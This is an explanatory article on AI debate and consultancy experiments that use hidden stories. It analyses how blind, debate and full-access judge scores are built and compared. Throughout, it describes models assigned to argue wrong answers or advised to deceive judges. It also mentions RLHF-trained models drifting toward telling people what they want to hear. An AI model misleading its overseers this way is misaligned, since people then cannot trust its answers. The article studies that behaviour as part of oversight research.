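# Full source access as a ceiling in experiments on AI oversight

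## Judges, debaters and the hidden text

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising an AI system that is more capable, or better informed, than its supervisor. The problem arises from how developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score or rank a model's answers, a second model learns to predict those scores, and developers train the first model to produce answers with high predicted scores. This assumes that people can tell a good answer from a bad one. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that when people cannot, training produces models that sound truthful whether or not they are.

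Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, ranked tasks by how much a human supervisor can do unaided. A person can demonstrate some tasks, such as steering a robot gripper to pick up a block. A person can't demonstrate a backflip in an oddly jointed robot body, but can see whether the robot managed one. In harder tasks, the flaws in an answer can be too subtle for a human to find without help. Scalable oversight deals with these tasks, and Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, still describe getting reliable human feedback on them as a major challenge for AI safety.

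Proposed oversight methods are hard to test because a researcher has to compare their verdicts with the truth, and the methods are meant for questions where nobody knows the truth.

### Sandwiching

In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Cotra (2021) proposed a way round this. The opening example was medical advice from GPT-3, an early large language model. GPT-3 had learned enough about symptoms and remedies that it could probably give better advice than strangers on Reddit, but by default it just continued whatever text it received, with good advice or bad. Cotra asked how people who know less medicine than the model could get its best advice, and how they would know when they had succeeded.

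Cotra suggested picking a task on which the model is more capable than one group of people and less capable than another, then helping the less capable group reproduce the more capable group's judgments. For example, people who cannot code would try to train a coding model as well as professional engineers could. People who know only one language would try to do the same with a translation model, using a dictionary. Cotra called this "sandwiching". Researchers can check the results because experts exist, although the supervisors cannot consult them.

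Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) turned the idea into an experimental design with three parties in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. The non-experts understand the task and want to do it well but lack some of the knowledge or skill it requires. The model has most of that knowledge or skill but cannot be relied on to use it honestly. The experts have everything they need but take no part until the end, when they grade what the non-experts achieved. Bowman and colleagues treat the experts' evaluation as an upper bound on the quality of supervision. The later practice of comparing a judge with someone who has seen everything comes from this design.

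Sandwiching experiments test whether laypeople can be brought up to the level of existing experts. Their wider relevance depends on Cotra's starting assumption that techniques which lift weaker people to expert level have a good chance of still working once the model has surpassed the best experts. If that assumption fails, a successful experiment shows little beyond the laypeople's improvement.

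Recruiting both groups is slow and expensive, so researchers looked for cheaper ways to run sandwiching experiments. A commenter on Cotra's post suggested taking people who could do the task and either giving them too little time or withholding some of the relevant facts. Bowman and colleagues used a time limit for one of their two tasks. They gave participants five minutes with a story that takes 15 to 30 minutes to read, plus a chatbot to question about it. They also scored everyone against an existing answer key instead of using experts. The time limit did not reliably turn participants into non-experts. One of the five participants on that task answered 89 percent of the questions correctly without the model's help, compared with 49 percent for the other four, and the researchers excluded that person from the results. The next experiments used the second method and withheld the story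 itself.

### Debate and consultancy

The best-studied method in these experiments is debate. In the version Irving and colleagues proposed, two AI agents receive a question, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and developers would train both agents to win it.

Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge sees only this one line of attack and reply, not a full survey of destinations, and the hope is that two strong opponents will steer it to the point that decides the question. The whole proposal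 rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and Irving and colleagues say that whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical matter.

"AI Safety via Debate" also considers material too large for a judge to take in, such as an enormous photograph of the sky or the entire internet. The agents would reveal small pieces of it as they argued. Each piece would have to be genuine, because no one can usefully debate a coin toss if the coin is never shown. Hidden sources have been part of debate research since the paper's first experiment, in which the judge was an image classifier that saw only four or six pixels of a handwritten digit, all chosen by the debating agents.

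Later experiments with text keep this outline but vary the details. Michael and colleagues had human debaters write opening statements at the same time and then take turns. The judge posted a running probability for each answer, asked questions and chose when to stop, with a small penalty for each extra round. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used language models as debaters and fixed the length at three rounds. In both studies the researchers assigned the sides, so one debater always argued for the wrong answer.

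To test whether the opponent in a debate matters, Michael and colleagues compared debate with a format that has no opponent, which they called consultancy. A single consultant argues for one answer, and the judge asks questions. A coin flip decides whether the consultant defends the right answer or the wrong one. The consultant may write and quote twice as much per round as a single debater, so the judge gets the same amount of text in either format.

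Consultancy is meant as a worst case of RLHF. In both, a person who cannot check the facts deals with a single expert who cannot be trusted. A model trained with RLHF may drift into telling people what they want to hear, but a consultant assigned the wrong answer tries to mislead from the start. The comparison is also deliberately harsh because a coin flip decides whether the consultant defends the right answer, while a real model might well be right more than half the time. The even odds match those a judge faces at the start of a debate.

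That choice makes consultancy easy for debate to beat, because a judge who accepts every consultant's answer scores 50 percent, whatever information the consultant has. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, concede that consultancy of this kind is probably a weak baseline for this reason. They also tested open consultancy, an idea from Roger (2024), in *Open consultancy*, in which the consultant picks the answer it will defend. They wanted to know whether a model that already has the wrong answer can persuade a weaker judge to accept it, because training on that judge's verdicts would then amplify the mistake. On their hidden-text tasks the consultant picked correctly 88 percent of the time, so a judge who always accepted its answer would have scored the same. In the open form, it matters most whether the judge notices anything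 wrong in the remaining 12 percent. The open form is also closer to ordinary life. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that a person deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer is already in a consultancy.

### The QuALITY stories

Most of this work uses one dataset, *QuALITY*, which Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) designed as a reading test that nobody could pass by skimming. They collected 381 English texts averaging about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process). Most are science fiction stories from Project Gutenberg, and the rest are magazine articles and other non-fiction. They hired 22 writers, most with a background in literature or teaching, to read each text in full and write questions with four possible answers.

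Two groups of annotators then tried the questions. The fast group saw the question and options first, had 40 seconds to skim the text or search it for keywords, and had 5 more seconds to choose an answer after the text disappeared. The slow group read the whole text with no time limit, answered, and reported whether the question had a single best answer, how much of the text one needed to answer it, and which wrong option was the most tempting. Pang and colleagues kept 6,737 questions that most slow readers found clear and answerable. The 3,360 questions that most of the fast group got wrong, about half of the total, form a subset called HARD. The question writers earned bonuses for producing such questions.

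Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues both filtered the questions further, using only HARD questions about the Gutenberg stories that every slow reader had answered correctly. They also cut the four options to two, the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, so that a debate has two sides and a guesser scores 50 percent. Michael and colleagues also dropped any question that the slow readers thought a sentence or two could settle, because a single well-chosen quote would end that debate.

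### Why hide the story

Hiding the story makes an ordinary literate adult a non-expert, and anyone who has read it can serve as the expert. Researchers therefore don't have to find, for example, people ignorant of chemistry and chemists to grade them. They also know the right answer throughout, because careful readers have already agreed on it. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael presents this setup as a stand-in for sandwiching proper, used because repeatable tests of the real thing are hard to devise. Radhakrishnan (2023), in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, called the task "Hidden Passage QuALITY".

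Fiction helps here because judges can't use general knowledge to work out what an invented character did. Michael and colleagues asked their judges for a probability before each debate, and in 91 percent of debates the judge's estimate was between 45 and 55 percent. However, the stories are in the public domain, so a language model may have been trained on them. This is one reason to test the model on the questions alone first.

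A judge who cannot see the story cannot tell whether a debater is inventing it. The experiments therefore use verified quotes: software compares each quoted passage with the text and marks exact matches. Khan and colleagues note that without such a tool, the debater with the wrong answer could make up a different story in which that answer is right. They told their judges to trust only marked passages as quotations. The mark shows only that the words appear in the text, so a debater can still quote a sentence out of context.

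### Three judges, one question

An invented example shows how the comparison works. In a story of about 6,000 words, Ines, the last survivor at a mining station, sends away a rescue ship. The question is why she does this. Answer A is that she will not leave her brother's grave. Answer B, which is correct, is that she believes the crew is carrying a fever.

The blind judge sees only the question and the two answers. Both answers, grief and contagion, are plausible reasons to refuse a ship, so this judge has to guess.

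Another judge reads a debate. The debater for A gives a verified quote in which Ines says over the radio, "I won't leave Tomas out here alone." The debater for B quotes a later page, where she counts the days since the ship last docked and stops at nine, and an earlier page that says the fever appears on the tenth day. B's debater adds that the line about Tomas was an excuse for the crew. A's debater calls that speculation. The judge has to choose between two accounts of how three accurate quotes fit together.

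The full-access judge reads the story and answers without hearing from debaters. This judge knows about the fever before reaching the radio call, and reads that Ines switches off the set and starts burning the mail the ship had dropped.

One would expect the blind judge to do worst over many such questions, the debate judge better, and the full-access judge best. Khan and colleagues found this order for language-model judges (48, 76 and 92.5 percent). Different papers use different names for these judges.

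| Reference point | What the judge sees | Khan and colleagues | Kenton and colleagues | Michael and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind judge | Question and answers | Naive judge | QA without article | No separate test; judges give a probability before the debate |
| Judge of a debate | Question, answers, arguments and verified quotes | Non-expert judge | Debate | Non-expert judge |
| Full-access judge | Question, answers and whole story | Expert judge | QA with article | An estimated upper bound |

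Khan and colleagues call both the debaters and the full-access judge "experts", but their only expertise is access to the story.

If the judge of a debate performs nearly as well as the full-access judge, the clash of arguments may have exposed the false account. Alternatively, the judge may have lacked only a few sentences, which the debaters supplied. A decent search tool might have found the lines about the fever without any debate. The result alone therefore doesn't show whether the protocol does more than pass on missing text.

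The judge in these experiments has an unusual handicap that half an hour of reading the story would remove. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that their strong and weak parties differ only in access to information, and Kenton and colleagues call the restriction on the judge artificial. A layperson can have every relevant page and still not understand a graduate chemistry problem. Bowman, in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, wanted to move on to questions of that sort, on which even careful judges with good resources would need the debaters. Does success with a hidden story predict success on questions where the judge lacks ability rather than access?

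## How the full-access comparison is built

An error in either the blind or the full-access score changes how successful a debate looks, so the result depends partly on how far both scores can be trusted. Khan and colleagues describe their procedure in enough detail to follow step by step. Kenton and colleagues reused the QuALITY questions from that study and adapted its prompts, and *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) still uses the same arrangement of informed debaters and an uninformed judge.

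### Choosing the questions

From the HARD questions, which most fast readers got wrong, Khan and colleagues kept those that every slow reader answered correctly. They added three further conditions:

- Every slow reader called the question answerable and unambiguous.
- Slow readers gave an average rating of at least 1.5 for how much of the text one needs, where 1 means a sentence or two and 4 means most or all of it.
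- The question writer's intended answer matched the one the readers voted for.

This selection widens the gap between the full-access and blind scores. Requiring perfect results from slow readers raises the full-access score, because the remaining questions can be settled by careful reading. The blind score falls because requiring poor results from fast readers removes many questions that people can answer by skimming or by common sense. A random sample of reading questions would probably show a smaller gap.

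The filter leaves some clues to the answers in the questions and options. Pang and colleagues trained models on these without the stories, and the best of them scored 43.3 percent on the full test set and 38.2 percent on HARD questions. Guessing among the four options would give 25 percent.

Unanimous agreement is also limited evidence that a question is sound, because only three slow readers answered each question in the dataset's training portion and five in the other portions. If a question has two equally good answers and each reader picks one at random, three readers will all pick the writer's answer one time in eight, and five readers one time in 32. So a few bad questions will get through, more of them from the training portion, which supplied 400 of the questions that Khan and colleagues used with model judges.

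For human judges, Khan and colleagues also checked each question by hand and dropped any that no longer made sense with only two options, such as those with "all of the above" as an answer. Human judges could see only one question per story because, unlike a model, a person remembers the story from earlier questions. That left 200 questions for all the human experiments, 47 of them in the final test.

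### From story to transcript

Each debater model receives the story, the question, both answers and the debate so far, and is told which answer to defend. It plans in private notes and then writes an argument, and the judge sees only the argument. Both debaters get the same instructions and are not told whose answer is correct. Khan and colleagues tried giving the debater with the wrong answer separate advice on how to deceive. Judges became more accurate, but usually because that debater then admitted it was defending the wrong answer. A debate score can rise this way without the judge getting better at telling good arguments from bad ones.

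Debaters put their quotes between special tags, and the verification software does not check words in ordinary quotation marks. It converts the quote and the story to lower case, strips their punctuation, compares them, and labels the quote verified or unverified. Stripping punctuation allows for small copying errors, but it also means that a character's question, "He is dead?", would pass as the statement "He is dead."

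Kenton and colleagues used a similar check but asked for "passages" instead of "quotes". When asked for quotes, models had tended to pick only dialogue, and found nothing to cite in articles without it.

The labels are useless if the judge ignores them, as the first model judges did. Khan and colleagues tested this on 150 questions by taking finished debates and relabelling one side's verified quotes as unverified. With their early instructions, the judge's accuracy hardly changed. With stricter instructions, accuracy was high when the relabelled quotes came from the side arguing for the wrong answer and low when they came from the side arguing for the right one, as it should be if the judge relies on the labels.

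Khan and colleagues also had to control length, because model judges favour longer arguments. In a tournament between debaters aiming for 100, 200 or 300 words, the wordier ones did better. They therefore asked for about 100 words per argument, with a minimum of 70 and a maximum of 150. They generated three drafts for every one they needed and trimmed the overlong ones if too few fitted. Two debaters over three rounds can write at most 900 words.

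The cap also keeps the judge from seeing most of the story. Michael and colleagues point out that debaters with unlimited room could reveal the entire story, which would give the judge full access. The median story in Khan and colleagues' experiments has about 7,000 tokens, so debaters could not reproduce most of it in 900 words even if they only quoted.

Model judges can also favour an answer because of its position. If the right answer always came first, a judge who always chose the first answer would score 100 percent, but only 50 percent if researchers averaged over both orders. Khan and colleagues showed the judge every transcript twice, once with the answers and arguments swapped. They could do this without new debates because they had kept answer letters and opponents' names out of the debaters' instructions. The swap was essential because, as they privately told Kenton and colleagues,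 the right answer always came first when they used only one order. Kenton and colleagues randomised the order instead. They found that judging both orders made no significant difference to average accuracy, and concluded that randomising is enough.

Tournaments between different debaters also need to account for some answers being easier to defend than others. In *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, each debater argues both sides of a question, and the researchers average the results.

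### Three runs of one judge

The last step is to score the blind, debate and full-access judges, using the same model for all three. If a stronger model read the story, its lead over the blind judge would reflect both its access to the text and its greater skill.

Khan and colleagues used the same model for the judges but gave them different kinds of instructions. They told the blind judge and the judge of the debate to reason step by step before answering, but told the full-access judge to output only its final answer. GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model released in 2023, therefore scored 92.5 percent by reading a long story and answering immediately. Reasoning first might have raised that score, and matching instructions would have removed this doubt. The evidence on this is mixed, and when Kenton and colleagues had judges reason first, accuracy fell or did not change significantly.

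*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) calls the blind judge a weak baseline for tasks like these, because a judge who reads a debate gets information from the text that the blind judge doesn't.

### Ceilings for human judges

Both Khan et al. and Michael et al. estimated the ceiling instead of measuring it by giving their human judges the stories. Measuring it would have added little time to the study by Khan et al., which used more than a thousand hours of judges' time. At 15 to 30 minutes per story, one careful reading of all 47 test stories would have taken at most about 24 hours.

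Khan and colleagues took a figure of 89 percent from the dataset paper. They called it a lower bound because they had kept only questions that every slow reader answered correctly, which people should find easier than HARD questions in general. Having two options instead of four should also help.

However, the 89 percent is the score of a majority vote, not of an individual reader. Pang and colleagues took 367 questions about 20 texts and had three new people answer each one after reading the text. The majority vote was right on 93.5 percent of all the questions, 97.0 percent of the easier ones and 89.1 percent of the HARD ones. A majority vote can be more accurate than the people voting. If each reader is right with probability *p* and they err independently, at least two of the three are right with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³, so readers who were each right 80 percent of the time would reach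 about 90 percent together. Real readers probably get the same bad questions wrong, which makes voting less helpful, but a single reader could still score below 89 percent.

The sample is also small. Judging from the three percentages, it held about 160 HARD questions, so the margin of error is roughly five points either way. The readers and the debate judges were also different people. Khan and colleagues had trained 30 judges and kept the 21 who agreed best with the others and explained their decisions well. The 89 percent is a reasonable guess at how such judges would do with the story, but the data do not establish it as a lower bound.

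Michael and colleagues worked from the quality of the answer key. After each debate, the debaters, who had read the story, rated the answer marked as correct on a scale from 1 (definitely incorrect) to 5 (definitely correct), with 3 for a completely arguable case. They gave a 3 in 10 percent of cases, a 2 in 1 percent and a 1 in 2 percent. The other 87 percent were 4s and 5s. The estimate counts those as correct, each 3 as a coin flip, and the 1s and 2s as wrong:

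87 + (10 × 0.5) + (3 × 0) = 92 percent

Michael and colleagues report a result of about 92.5 percent. The difference is due to rounding, since the unrounded shares could produce anything from about 91 to 93 percent.

This is the score an error-free reader would get against an imperfect key. A measured score could be lower because real readers make mistakes. It could also be higher because, as Michael and colleagues acknowledge, a reader can sometimes guess which answer the question writer intended while disagreeing with it. The ratings may be somewhat biased too, since half of the debaters had just argued against the answer they were rating.

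The estimate of about 92.5 percent happens to match GPT-4-Turbo's measured score with access to the story, so the two are easy to confuse.

| Ceiling | What the figure is | Answer options |
|---|---|---|
| 92.5%, Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo's measured accuracy with the whole story | Two |
| 89%, borrowed from Pang and colleagues | Majority vote of three human readers on HARD questions | Four |
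| About 92.5%, Michael and colleagues | Estimated score of an error-free reader, given flaws in the answer key | Two |

GPT-4-Turbo's missing 7.5 points could come from misreading, bad questions or both. The human estimate falls short by the same amount, but entirely because of bad questions. The matching scores therefore don't show that GPT-4-Turbo reads as well as a careful person.

Another weakness of the human results in Khan and colleagues' study is that each score comes from a different set of questions. Judges answered 47 questions after reading debates. Blind human judges scored 60 percent on a separate batch of 24, and the 89 percent comes from Pang and colleagues' sample. With only 24 questions, a few easy ones make a large difference. If everyone could guess five correctly and flipped a coin on the rest, the blind score would be about 60 percent.

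### Errors in the answer key

Wrong labels lower the ceiling but don't change the score of a judge who guesses. Suppose each question has two options, the key marks the wrong one on a share *e* of questions, and a judge finds the true answer with probability *a*. The judge's measured accuracy is *a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*. If 3 percent of labels are wrong, a perfect reader scores 97 percent, while a judge who guesses still scores 50 percent. A judge who reaches the true answer through a good debate loses points on the same mislabeled questions as the perfect reader.

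QuALITY has some errors of this kind. The writer's answer differed from the readers' majority answer on 274 of the 7,620 questions that Pang and colleagues originally collected, so it was useful that Khan and colleagues required the two to match. *L-Eval* (2023), a set of tests for models that read long texts, took 202 questions on 20 QuALITY stories and corrected or deleted those with annotation errors. Michael and colleagues blamed a bad question in about three of the human debates that their judges got wrong, or 13 percent.

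Ambiguous questions are a subtler problem because their "right" answer is whatever the question writer had in mind. Michael and colleagues told everyone how the questions were created and asked judges to pick the answer marked as correct. On ambiguous questions, a judge can gain points by guessing how question writers think, which has little to do with finding out what happened in the story.

### Stories the judge already knows

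A judge model that memorized parts of a story during training can still answer some questions about it when the text is hidden. If it can answer 20 percent of two-choice questions from memory and guesses on the rest, it will score about 60 percent without the text. The same memorization can help it judge the debates, and some of the credit for its correct verdicts would wrongly go to the debaters.

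Michael and colleagues thought GPT-4 had probably seen the QuALITY stories in training. This did not affect their own results, because their judges were people and the AI debaters had the text anyway, but they warned that it could affect later work with AI judges. In *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, Atmakuru and Goyal (2026) treat the QuALITY texts as ones that models did not see in pre-training, so they trained their models on the texts before testing what the models knew. Both views may be partly right, since a model can be trained on an obscure story and remember almost nothing of it. Atmakuru and Goyal used six open models with at most 30 billion parameters, and larger models may remember more.

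GPT-4-Turbo's blind score of 48 percent suggests that it could not recall the stories from the questions alone. It might still recall them during a debate, which also supplies long verbatim quotes and an account of the plot. A stricter test would give the blind judge the title and author. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) does something similar when it tests models on QuALITY without the texts, using a prompt where each example question names a famous book and its author before asking about the plot.

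Other benchmarks remove questions that models can answer from memory. *RECON* (2026), a test of memory in AI agents, gave three models 1,604 questions without the source material, allowed them to abstain, and discarded the 190 questions that at least two models got right. *SagaScale* (2026), which uses full-length novels, is stricter and drops a question if any model answers it without the book. No model scored above 11.7 percent on the remaining questions without the book.

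That rule would fail on questions with two options. If three models guessed at random, at least one would be right on seven out of eight questions, so the filter would discard most of the good questions. The models would have guessed wrong on the few that remained, which would make the blind score look too low. Allowing models to abstain, as in *RECON*, reduces the problem, but Khan and colleagues told their blind judge always to choose an answer. Researchers could instead ask each question many times, with the options in both orders, and look for consistently correct answers, although these might also reflect clues in the wording.

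### Judges who read badly

A full-access score depends on how well the judge reads the source. When Pang and colleagues released QuALITY in 2021, the best model scored 55.4 percent using excerpts from the text, only 12 points more than the same type of model scored with no text. Human readers scored 93.5 percent. Much of the difficulty was in finding the relevant sentences. When the researchers used the correct answer to search for excerpts, which gives the model a strong hint, the best score rose to 78.3 percent. With models like these as judges, good debaters could easily have pushed the score above the supposed ceiling by pointing to the right passages.

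In 2024, Kenton and colleagues tested four judge models of varying strength on three tasks with hidden texts, and all four did best when they could read the text themselves. Stronger judges tended to score higher, so a study that changes the judge has to measure the ceiling again.

How much full access helps also depends on which text is hidden. Besides QuALITY, Kenton and colleagues used BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles. A model may know the answers without reading the articles. They also adapted GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, by hiding an expert's explanation of the correct answer, so a judge with full access reads the explanation and has little left to work out.

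GPT-4-Turbo's scores date from January 2024, and much stronger models are now available. A current model may read the stories better and have memorized more of them, which would raise its accuracy both with and without the story. Anyone using one as a judge needs to measure both on the same questions, and to include the title and author in the test without the story.

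## How close debate comes to full access

In the strongest published results, debate judges closed most of the gap between guessing and the score expected of someone who had read the story. Most of the published scores date from 2023 and 2024. The people in those experiments would probably do about as well today, but the models, such as GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, are several generations old, so their scores are mainly of historical interest.

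### Human judges

In two 2022 studies, people debated QuALITY questions in one or two turns, and as Kenton and colleagues recount, neither format significantly improved the judges' accuracy. Michael and colleagues then tried longer debates, let the judges ask questions, and recruited skilled debaters. Their 19 participants, who served as both debaters and judges, included 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team.

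The judges chose the right answer in 84 percent of 154 debates and 74 percent of 96 consultancies. Debate judges fell 8.5 points short of the estimated ceiling of about 92.5 percent, though the debaters' quotes revealed only 3.5 percent of the story on average, or fewer than 200 words. Judges did worse in consultancies even though consultants revealed 5.8 percent of the story and took four rounds on average instead of 2.7.

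The ten-point lead over consultancy is only just statistically significant (p = 0.04). Some of it could also come from who took part, because debates began in February 2023, the researchers developed consultancy only in June, and the set of participants changed over those months. The researchers ran checks with partial controls and stood by the result.

Much of the remaining gap between debate and full access came from mistakes that better debating and judging might avoid. In 46 percent of the debates that ended with the wrong verdict, the debater with the right answer had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. In 33 percent, the judge had stopped too early, either after a single round or immediately after switching sides. Accuracy also varied considerably between judges. Everyone in the better half scored at least 90 percent, and the top two made no mistakes in the 36 debates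 they judged between them. Those two were singled out after the results were in, so luck probably explains part of their record.

Michael and colleagues also replaced the human debaters and consultants with GPT-4. Human judges then scored 78 percent in debate and 80 percent in consultancy, a difference too small to be meaningful with 87 debates and 76 consultancies. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much new text per round as people did and often repeated itself. When it defended the wrong answer as a consultant, judges still chose the right one 87 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent when the consultant was human. Judges can therefore score well in consultancy simply because the consultant is bad at deception.

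Khan and colleagues got better debates from a newer model, GPT-4-Turbo. It wrote 16 drafts of each argument, and a copy that could not see the story picked the most persuasive one. Human judges reading these debates were right 88 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent in consultancy and 60 percent when blind. Letting the judges question the debaters made no difference to accuracy.

Judges answered correctly 88 percent of the time when GPT-4-Turbo debated and 84 percent of the time when university debaters did. This doesn't establish that GPT-4-Turbo argued better, because the judges were different people and Khan and colleagues filtered out ambiguous questions more strictly. The stricter filtering alone could account for the difference.

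The remaining errors were similar in the two studies. Khan and colleagues read every case where a judge chose the wrong answer. In 67 percent of the failed debates, the debater with the right answer had chosen its quotes badly, often leaving out a line that would have settled the question. Judges' inattention contributed to 25 percent.

### Model judges

In 2023 Anthropic trained a debater and a judge together, starting from versions of its Claude 2 model. Each debater wrote a single argument without seeing its opponent's. On 500 questions held back from training, the judge's accuracy rose from 73.1 to 77.7 percent. A blind judge trained on the same questions and answers stayed at about 67 percent, because it had only memorised answers, which didn't help on new questions.

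Anthropic's researchers found that the judge's lead over the blind judge grew from about 6 points to about 11. They did not compare the judge with one who could read the story. They hoped to reach that ceiling eventually, but when they set their criteria for success, they thought doing so would probably require at least training the judge.

Khan and colleagues did measure the ceiling for a model judge. With GPT-4-Turbo as both debater and judge, accuracy was 48 percent blind, 54 percent in consultancy, 76 percent in debate and 92.5 percent with the whole story. Anthropic's trained judge reached almost the same accuracy in debate, but debate added about 11 points to its blind accuracy, compared with 28 for Khan and colleagues' judge. The two teams chose their questions differently, and more of Anthropic's may have been answerable from the wording alone.

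The 54 percent score for consultancy is partly due to the judge as well as the format. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) point out in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* that this judge agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90 percent of the time, which keeps the score close to 50 percent. Human judges were less credulous and scored 78 percent.

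| Judge and debaters | Blind | Consultancy | Debate | Full access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People judging people, Michael and colleagues | Not tested | 74% | 84% | About 92.5%, estimated |
| People judging GPT-4, Michael and colleagues | Not tested | 80% | 78% | About 92.5%, estimated |
| People judging GPT-4-Turbo, Khan and colleagues | 60% | 78% | 88% | 89%, borrowed |
| GPT-4-Turbo judging itself, Khan and colleagues | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5%, measured |

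All these results come from one dataset. Kenton and colleagues tested whether the pattern holds elsewhere, using 128 questions from each of their three tasks with a hidden article. (They also ran tasks with nothing hidden, where the results were mixed.) Gemini 1.5 Pro debated, and the judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro itself.

With the three tasks pooled, every judge did best when it read the article. For the three stronger judges, debate came next, ahead of consultancy and answering with no information. Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, did no better with a debate than with no information. Kenton and colleagues conclude that even a weak model uses information best when it gets it directly rather than "filtered through oversight".

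Gemma 7B could use an article but not an argument about it, which suggests that judging a debate is a separate skill. Kenton and colleagues suspect that training is part of the reason. Developers train and test models mostly on answering questions, and seldom on weighing two opposed accounts of a text. If so, part of the gap between debate and full access is due to inexperienced judges, and training could narrow it. Anthropic's 4.6-point gain from training modestly supports this, although its debaters improved at the same time.

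Kenton and colleagues also compared open consultancy with open debate, in which one debater chooses its answer and the opponent has to take the other. On the hidden-article tasks, judges were more accurate overall in open consultancy, because the adviser usually chose correctly and judges mostly agreed with it. When the AI chose wrongly, however, judges noticed far more often in debate. Average accuracy therefore ranks open consultancy higher even though judges miss more of the AI's mistakes in that format. Comparisons with full access that use average accuracy have the same problem.

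### Performance gap recovered

Raw accuracies are hard to compare when judges start from different places, as the Anthropic and GPT-4-Turbo judges did. Khan and colleagues therefore also report the performance gap recovered, the share of the distance between the blind and full-access scores that a protocol closes:

performance gap recovered = (protocol accuracy − blind accuracy) / (full-access accuracy − blind accuracy)

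A protocol that leaves the judge guessing scores 0, and one that makes the judge as accurate as a reader of the story scores 100 percent. For GPT-4-Turbo judging debates, with the unrounded debate score of 75.6 percent, the result is

(75.6 − 48) / (92.5 − 48) = 27.6 / 44.5 = 62 percent

The same calculation gives about 13 percent for consultancy. With the same 92.5 percent ceiling, Anthropic's judge would have recovered about 42 percent of its gap, even though it was slightly more accurate than GPT-4-Turbo.

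*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) introduced the measure. They trained a strong model on labels produced by a weaker one and measured how much of the strong model's ability remained. The lower reference point was the weak model's accuracy, and the upper one was the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels, so the gap between them was a difference in capability. In Khan and colleagues' version, both reference points come from the same judge, without the story and with it, so the gap is a difference in information. A recovery of 62 percent in one kind of experiment therefore gives no basis for predicting the recovery in the other.

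The ratio can also make a result sound better than it is. GPT-4-Turbo answered 7.5 percent of questions incorrectly after reading the story and 24.4 percent after reading a debate. It recovered most of the gap but still made more than three times as many mistakes as it did after reading the story.

Nobody measured the ceiling for the human judges in the same study, so how close debate comes to full access for them depends on which estimate of the ceiling one uses. The table below includes the two estimates, 89 and about 92.5 percent, along with 100 percent, which assumes perfect readers and a perfect answer key.

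| Assumed ceiling | Gap recovered in debate | Gap recovered in consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| 89% | 97% | 62% |
| 92.5% | 86% | 55% |
| 100% | 70% | 45% |

Although the judges' answers are the same in every row, debate is practically as good as reading the story when measured against the first ceiling, but leaves nearly a third of the gap open when measured against the last.

Another result from the same experiment suggests that 89 percent is too low a ceiling. When Khan and colleagues combined up to six people's verdicts on each question, giving more weight to confident ones, accuracy in debate rose from 88 percent to between 95 and 98 percent, depending on the weighting. These judges had never seen the stories, yet as a group they scored higher than the 89 percent attributed to people who had. The 89 percent was also a majority vote, so it isn't low because it came from a single reader.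 Khan and colleagues' strict selection probably left questions with very few errors in the answer key. In that case, the ceiling for a careful reader was probably in the high nineties. A ceiling of 98 percent would mean that single judges recovered about 74 percent of the gap.

Michael and colleagues did not give their human judges a separate blind test, but nearly all the judges began close to even odds. With 50 percent as the assumed blind score and 92.5 percent as the ceiling, the judges recovered about 80 percent of the gap in debate and 56 percent in consultancy.

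### Why the ratio is unstable

The blind score for Khan and colleagues' human judges is also uncertain, because it comes from a separate batch of 24 questions. With about twenty judgments per question, the average for that batch is reliable, but the 47 questions used for the debates may have been easier or harder to guess.

An error in the blind score matters less the closer a protocol's score is to the ceiling. Suppose the ceiling is 92.5 percent. If the true blind score on the 47 questions were 50 percent, debate would recover 89 percent of the gap and consultancy 66 percent. If it were 70 percent, those figures would fall to 80 and 36 percent. Debate scores close to the ceiling, so its result is sensitive mainly to errors in the ceiling, while consultancy scores lower and depends more on an accurate blind score. Near the 92.5 percent ceiling, raising the ceiling by one point lowers the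 debate figure by 2.6 points, while raising the blind score by one point lowers it by only 0.4.

An error in the protocol's own score also produces a larger error in the share of the gap recovered. The human judges' gap was 32.5 percentage points, so each point of accuracy in debate changes that share by about 3 points. Before the final test, Khan and colleagues ran several smaller trials with different questions and versions of the debaters. Across all the experiments, human accuracy in debates between the GPT-4 models ranged from 86 to 92 percent. With the other two scores unchanged, debate would recover between 80 and 98 percent of the gap.

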